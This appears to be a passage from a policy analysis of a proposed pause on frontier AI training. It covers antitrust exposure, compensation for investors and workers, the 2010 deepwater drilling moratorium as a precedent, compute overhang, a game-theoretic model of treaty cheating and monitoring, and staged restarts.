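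Publishing the triggers for a halt in advance is a compromise between giving notice and acting by surprise. *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* quotes a suggestion by Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, that both sides of the AI debate agree now on events that would justify a slowdown, such as unemployment above 25% or a super-pandemic. Both sides could accept, because people who think the danger is exaggerated don't expect such events and worried people do. But according to the same commentary, probably no one would honour the deal, since developers have already passed several points that people once considered obvious red lines.

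Another weakness of Buterin's examples is that training would stop only after a disaster. A trigger based on what models can do would stop training sooner, but a developer close to the limit would have reason to avoid running capability tests, so someone else would have to run them. Either kind of trigger would help investors, because a lender that knew the trigger could charge for the risk, and a cloud contract could state in advance what happens to the rent.

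Governments could also tighten limits in steps. In an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, recommends starting with domestic rules, for example 80% of compute for customers and 20% for research and development. If a government cut capability research from 50% of a developer's compute to nothing in four equal quarterly steps, customers' compute would rise by 28% in the first quarter instead of 111% at once. If demand grew 1.6-fold a year, it would grow about 12% in that quarter and absorb nearly half of the added compute.

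If the danger were close, allowing another year of research to smooth the adjustment would be hard to justify. A government could still publish its trigger for a halt, contract rules and aid programmes in advance. It could then order an immediate halt when the trigger was met, and suppliers would at least know how they would share the loss.

### Legal cover for companies that stop together

Developers that agreed among themselves to a halt could be taken to court under US antitrust law, which forbids competitors to agree to limit output. A joint halt would limit the supply of new models. On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that public support for a slowdown by the companies' leaders amounted to such an agreement (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026).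 The suit may fail because similar public statements do not usually prove an agreement, but a signed commitment to stop training would be much easier to challenge.

A safety motive would be a weak defence against an antitrust claim. In 1978 an engineers' association argued that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe buildings, and the US Supreme Court rejected that defence. Companies that lose private antitrust cases can owe three times the damage they caused. The damage from a halt would be hard to calculate, because customers would probably pay less for existing models but wait longer for better ones.

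Amodei has asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman has said that safety work need not wait for one. Most of the antitrust experts who responded to the US Chamber of Commerce for *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance may well be enough for companies that want to compare test results or security methods, but it would not protect a two-year joint halt, because it does not bind the courts or stop customers from suing.

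A government order would remove most of the antitrust difficulty, because companies that obey the same law have not made an agreement with one another. US law also generally protects their right to lobby for such an order. If Congress preferred a voluntary halt, it could pass an exemption that covered only training, set an end date and kept prices out of the discussions. A broader exemption could let developers protect their revenue by agreeing to restrict inference too, and customers would then lose the main benefit of a halt.

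### Who should bear the losses?

Ramzanali proposes that, if the market crashes, Congress should refuse to bail out AI companies and the financial firms behind them or, if it does give any relief, get something for the public in return, such as shares. Taking shares may be realistic. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* relays reports from June that senior Trump administration officials had discussed government stakes in major AI companies, and that Altman had floated OpenAI giving up shares voluntarily.

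Investors would have a better moral claim to compensation after a halt than after a crash, because the government would have caused part of their loss. Their legal claim would probably be weak. In 2002 the Supreme Court ruled that a 32-month ban on building around Lake Tahoe was not automatically a taking of property that required compensation. Those landowners could not build at all, whereas chip owners could still rent out their chips for inference.

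Any promise of help also affects what companies build beforehand. Ramzanali recounts that an OpenAI executive publicly hoped for federal guarantees on data centre and chip financing, though the company soon backed away from the remark. If lenders expected a rescue, they would lend to the riskiest projects at lower interest rates.

| Measure | Who pays | Does it reward reckless investment? |
|---|---|---|
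| Public purchase of compute for science and safety | Taxpayers | Little at prices set after the halt begins, a lot at earlier prices |
| Public cloud built from failed data centres | Taxpayers, after owners and lenders have taken losses | Very little |
| Cash compensation for lost value | Taxpayers | Yes, and most for those who bet most |
| Relief from contracts | Cloud companies, chip owners and their lenders | Somewhat, because developers escape promises they made too freely |
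| Emergency loans | Borrowers, or taxpayers if borrowers default | Yes, if the loans are cheap or go to insolvent firms |
| Help for workers | Taxpayers and employers | No |

Buying compute does the most good for the money, as long as the government pays a lower rent than today's. Renting all 3.6 million H100 equivalents that a halt would have released at the end of 2025 would cost $86 billion a year at October's rate of $2.74 an hour each. Renting a tenth of them would cost $8.6 billion, or about $4 billion if the rate fell to $1.25 an hour, which is close to what owners need to cover electricity and the falling value of their chips. Even a tenth would be more capacity than Anthropic's Colossus 1, and scientists and safety researchers would need time to find good uses for it, so the purchases should start small.

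Ramzanali proposes building a public cloud after a crash, when courts might auction bankrupt owners' buildings and chips at steep discounts. Congress could authorise the national laboratories and state computing centres to buy them. Researchers could then get computing time through the National AI Research Resource, an existing pilot programme. Ramzanali warns public bidders not to push up the price, since that would turn the purchase into a bailout.

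The plan suits a slump better than a halt. Fewer data centres would fail in a halt if customers kept buying inference, and chips bought for a two-year halt would have lost at least half their value by its end. Leasing chips would be cheaper for a short halt. But a government that owned the chips could keep them out of the rush to train when the halt ended.

Contract relief costs the taxpayer nothing directly, but suppliers still have loans to repay. If a developer postponed $10 billion of rent for two years without interest, a supplier that borrows at 8% would lose about $1.7 billion to interest. Emergency loans make sense for a sound company that cannot borrow because markets have frozen, but they do not help a company whose customer will not return. Since 2010, US law has required the Federal Reserve to offer emergency loans through broad programmes and barred it from lending to insolvent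 borrowers, so it could not easily rescue a single neocloud.

Laid-off workers have the strongest claim to help, and helping them would cost the least. Paying 50,000 of them $600 a week for a year would cost about $1.6 billion. Ramzanali would expand unemployment insurance as Congress did during the pandemic, when weekly claims rose from 2 million to 30 million. He finds that the extra payments steadied household finances and did little to discourage work. However, outdated computer systems delayed many payments, so he would modernise those systems before a crisis.

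### The deepwater drilling moratorium of 2010

The United States once stopped new work in an industry while existing operations continued. After the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in April 2010, killing 11 people, the government ordered a six-month halt to new drilling in deep water but let wells already in production keep pumping. A federal judge blocked the order in June, the government replaced it in July, and it lifted the replacement on 12 October, about seven weeks early.

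The Interior Department had estimated internally that the 2010 moratorium on offshore drilling would eliminate about 23,000 jobs. By September, a joint report from several federal agencies had lowered the estimate to a temporary loss of 8,000 to 12,000. *The Labor Market Effects of the 2010 Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Oil Drilling Moratorium* (2014), by the economist Joseph Aldy, found that employment and wages in the Louisiana parishes most dependent on oil were higher than he would have expected without the spill and the moratorium.

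Aldy's result reflects the combined effects of the spill, the clean-up and the moratorium. BP, which was responsible for the well, spent billions of dollars on the clean-up and hired many local people for it, so the moratorium alone may still have reduced employment. But rig owners kept most of their crews, because they expected to need them again and would have struggled to replace them. Many used the time to repair and upgrade their rigs.

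BP also gave $100 million to a fund for rig workers who lost their jobs. Fewer than 400 applied in the first round. The Baton Rouge Area Foundation, which ran the fund, later opened it to workers who supported the rigs, and rig workers received only a small part of the money. The fund was sized for predicted losses that mostly did not occur. Unemployment insurance avoids that mistake because it pays only people who lose work.

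Shell and the rig owner Noble agreed that Shell would pay a reduced rate while the moratorium stopped Noble's rigs from drilling, and that the contracts would run longer to make up for it. Anadarko, another oil company, tried to end a rig contract with Noble on the grounds that the moratorium was beyond its control, and Noble sued. AI developers and cloud companies could copy the Shell agreement, which kept the rigs available and divided the cost.

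Regulators had introduced stricter safety rules, and they did not approve the first new well of the kind covered by the moratorium until the end of February 2011, more than four months after it was lifted. An AI halt could end just as slowly if officials wrote the safety tests for new models only after the ban expired.

The job figures from the drilling moratorium are too reassuring as a guide to a training halt. The moratorium lasted less than five months, so employers could afford to keep idle crews. Rig owners could send rigs to other countries, but a worldwide halt would leave developers nowhere to train. BP also spent heavily in the affected towns, and no company would do the same in a training halt. The markets differ too, because stopping drilling put no extra oil on sale, whereas stopping training would release chips that compete with those already serving customers. The moratorium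 is therefore better evidence of how employers and contract partners behave during a short stoppage than of what happens to prices or share values in a long one.

### Chips bought for customers can go back to research

Compute keeps growing during a halt as long as cloud companies build for inference. At last year's rate of 2.6-fold growth, the stock would be 6.8 times as large after two years. A developer that then returned half of its chips to capability research would have 6.8 times as much research compute as before the halt. By Gan's square-root rule, its research would run 2.6 times as fast. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, by Tom Davidson, cites an AI Futures Project estimate that each tenfold increase in compute makes AI-driven progress about five times faster, which implies a 3.8-fold speedup here. If chip orders slumped and compute only doubled in two years, the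 speedup would be 1.4-fold by Gan's rule and 1.6-fold by the AI Futures Project's estimate.

A sudden restart would hurt customers as well. Their share of a developer's compute would drop from 95% to 45%, reversing the shift at the start of the halt. Under the earlier pricing formula, inference prices would rise by 86% at an elasticity of 1.2 and by 154% at 0.8. Such an increase could badly hurt companies that had built products around low inference prices.

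Davidson compares the growing stock of compute to dry tinder around a fire. He considers a much longer agreement, during which compute grows about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. If the agreement collapsed in 2033, a burst of AI progress that would once have taken a year could take two weeks. If it collapsed in 2040, the same progress could take less than a day. New methods would accumulate too, because companies would have published techniques that nobody was yet allowed to use.

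He would therefore start by banning the construction of chip factories and data centres while letting software improve slowly. His best argument is that governments can add compute later if that proves safer, but would find it very hard to destroy valuable existing compute. McCluskey doubts that speed is the main danger. In his review, *Plan A by AI 2040*, he argues that the risk depends heavily on how much researchers know about controlling AI when rapid progress begins, and that developers need not go as fast as their chips allow.

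McCluskey's answer is fairly persuasive for a two-year halt, because research would become a few times faster afterward and two years of safety work could outweigh that. It is much less persuasive for ten years of growth. Davidson's remedy would also harm customers greatly, as any building ban would. The halt that harms customers least leaves the most compute available for a sudden jump.

### Gan's agreement clock

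Growing compute could also make an agreement collapse before it was due to end. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a halt between a leading country and a follower six months behind. In the model, 81% of the follower's initial progress comes from copying the leader. Copying slows as the gap closes, so the follower would need 12 months to catch a leader that had stopped. Because both countries' compute doubles every six months during the halt, a follower that began cheating after one year would catch up in 8.6 months, and one that began after two years would catch up in 5.7 months.

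That shrinking period is the leader's window for noticing and responding. Gan gives each country a value of 2.5 if both comply, 3.2 if it cheats successfully and 1.0 if both race. Inspectors make *m* discoveries a month on average, so they catch a cheat within a window of *w* months with probability 1 − *e*^(−*mw*). A discovery sends both countries back to the race. Cheating does not pay if

*m* ≥ ln[(3.2 − 1.0)/(2.5 − 1.0)] / *w* = 0.383/*w*.

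Monitoring lowers each country's payoff by 27*m*, and neither country will accept a loss larger than the 1.5 it gains from cooperating. So *m* can be at most 1.5/27, or about 0.056, and the window must last at least 6.9 months. The follower's catch-up time drops below 6.9 months at month 18.9.

| Case | Cooperation is supportable until |
|---|---|
| Baseline | Month 18.9 |
| Both countries do the same verified safety research | Month 25.5 |
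| Monitoring costs half as much | Month 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| The leader needs two months to restart its research | Month 10.9 |
| The follower has the leader's compute and does not rely on copying | Never |

Matched safety research makes compliance safer. In Gan's analysis, it lowers the chance of catastrophe under cooperation from 10% to 6.8%, which raises the value of complying from 2.5 to 2.6. Each country then has less reason to cheat and will pay more for monitoring. Halving the cost of monitoring shortens the necessary window to 3.4 months. The limit of 31.8 months in that case exists only because Gan's halt lasts 36 months. After 31.8 months, training would legally resume before a cheat could catch up.

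By the same reasoning, the agreement could last to the end of the two-year reference case, even in the baseline, because from about month 16 or 17 the scheduled restart would come before the follower could catch up. This depends on everyone believing the end date. If governments seemed likely to extend the halt, the limit at month 18.9 would apply again. A slow response would also break the agreement, since needing even one month to restart moves the limit to month 14.8.

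Slower growth in compute would also help an agreement last. In Gan's baseline, cooperation fails once compute has grown about ninefold, which would take roughly 27 months if compute kept growing 2.6-fold a year, as it did last year. This method is rough, but when compute doubles every three months it gives a limit of 9.5 months, close to Gan's figure of 10.9. A slump in chip orders would therefore hurt suppliers but give an agreement more time.

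None of these dates is a forecast, because Gan chose the countries' values and the monitoring cost for illustration. The model also assumes that a country loses something decisive when its rival overtakes the frozen frontier, yet in Gan's simulation a leader that waited out all 36 months would still reach the most advanced AI first. If cheating also becomes easier for the leader as compute grows, the limit could move up to month 12.4. With the much higher catastrophe risks of the scenario behind the model, cooperation works only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. Before month 6.1, a race would be so dangerous that the leader would rather keep waiting than respond, and the follower would know it.

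### Plan A

The most detailed proposal for a long agreement is AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, known as Plan A. It recommends, but does not predict, a scenario in which the United States and China make a deal in 2029 and pause briefly. They then raise a shared limit on capabilities until models match top human experts, and pause again from about 2035 to 2040. Customers can use the models throughout.

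AI Futures Project's *Plan A* contains little about investors' losses, and it lists a model of AI companies' valuations and profit margins among the further research the group would like to see. The plan would probably hurt the leading developers, since they would have to publish their research methods. Kokotajlo expects many companies in many countries to reach the same level and AI to become a commodity. Two of the plan's authors were guests on an episode of the podcast *Buying Into the Singularity*, and the episode notes list why AI shares might do worse than a broad index as one of the topics.

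Under the proposal, the government would sell a limited number of permits for new compute and pay the proceeds to citizens as a dividend. Astral Codex Ten puts the dividend at $25,000 per person in 2033 and $1.6 million by 2035, after adjusting for extreme falls in prices. Those sums depend on US output growing by more than 80% a year, but McCluskey expects growth of 30% to 60%. A government that halted training for two years in the near future could not count on growth anywhere near these rates.

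In the scenario, the countries resume scaling in January 2030 because they have become confident that they can prevent model theft. Without that confidence, they would stay paused. The later pause could also continue indefinitely if nobody had solved the problem of controlling stronger AI. Astral Codex Ten explains the scenario's reasons for still not waiting too long. Agreements between rivals often collapse, as the nuclear deal with Iran did after barely two years. Hidden projects also gain ground, and better chips eventually let smaller groups train dangerous models.

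To discourage cheating, each country would place its new data centres where the other could destroy them. The most serious economic objection, raised by Forethought, is that by the mid-2030s carrying out the threat would also mean destroying chip factories and robots, which would make up most of the physical economy. A president facing that much destruction might hesitate for days, which could be long enough for the cheating country to win. Long before then, lenders would want a high return on buildings that a treaty leaves open to attack, so the plan could make inference more expensive even if everyone complied.

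Davidson also worries that China would catch up in compute and methods, and would be better placed to win a race if the deal failed. Other critics think superintelligence is far off, in which case the plan would bring little benefit for its costs, and some regard controls on compute as authoritarian. Some of the people who most fear AI want a complete halt instead. Semafor compares the politics of the plan to a fairy tale, and the plan's authors put the chance of anything like it at 5% to 20%. Several parts of the plan would still work in a smaller agreement, especially the rule that both countries raise the limit together.

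### Restarting in stages

Existing treaties offer little guidance on how to end a halt. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) surveyed arms-control and environmental agreements and found none that specified what would end the whole treaty. Most only explain how one country can leave. Finke recommends a fixed period during which a new organisation works out the conditions for safe development, followed by gradual increases in the limit on training compute.

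A fixed end date is easy to verify and lets cloud companies plan, but developers can spend the last months of the halt preparing to race. A council of experts could judge the risk more accurately, but companies would lobby it, and governments might reject its decision as a loss of sovereignty.

Finke would also let a country withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. He chose this period because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about that long, so members would have time to respond if an outsider began to catch up. Developers take much longer, 12 to 18 months, to arrange compute. Suppliers would therefore have to allow for demand for training chips returning before they could build any.

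The first stage could hold research compute at its pre-halt level. After two years of 2.6-fold annual growth, that would take only 7.4% of a developer's chips. Customers' share would fall from 95% to about 88%, and at an elasticity of 0.8 prices would rise by about 11% instead of 154%. Governments could announce the date of this first stage when the halt began and make each later increase depend on a safety review. Cloud companies would then know when some training demand would return, and developers would have no set date for putting all their new chips into research.
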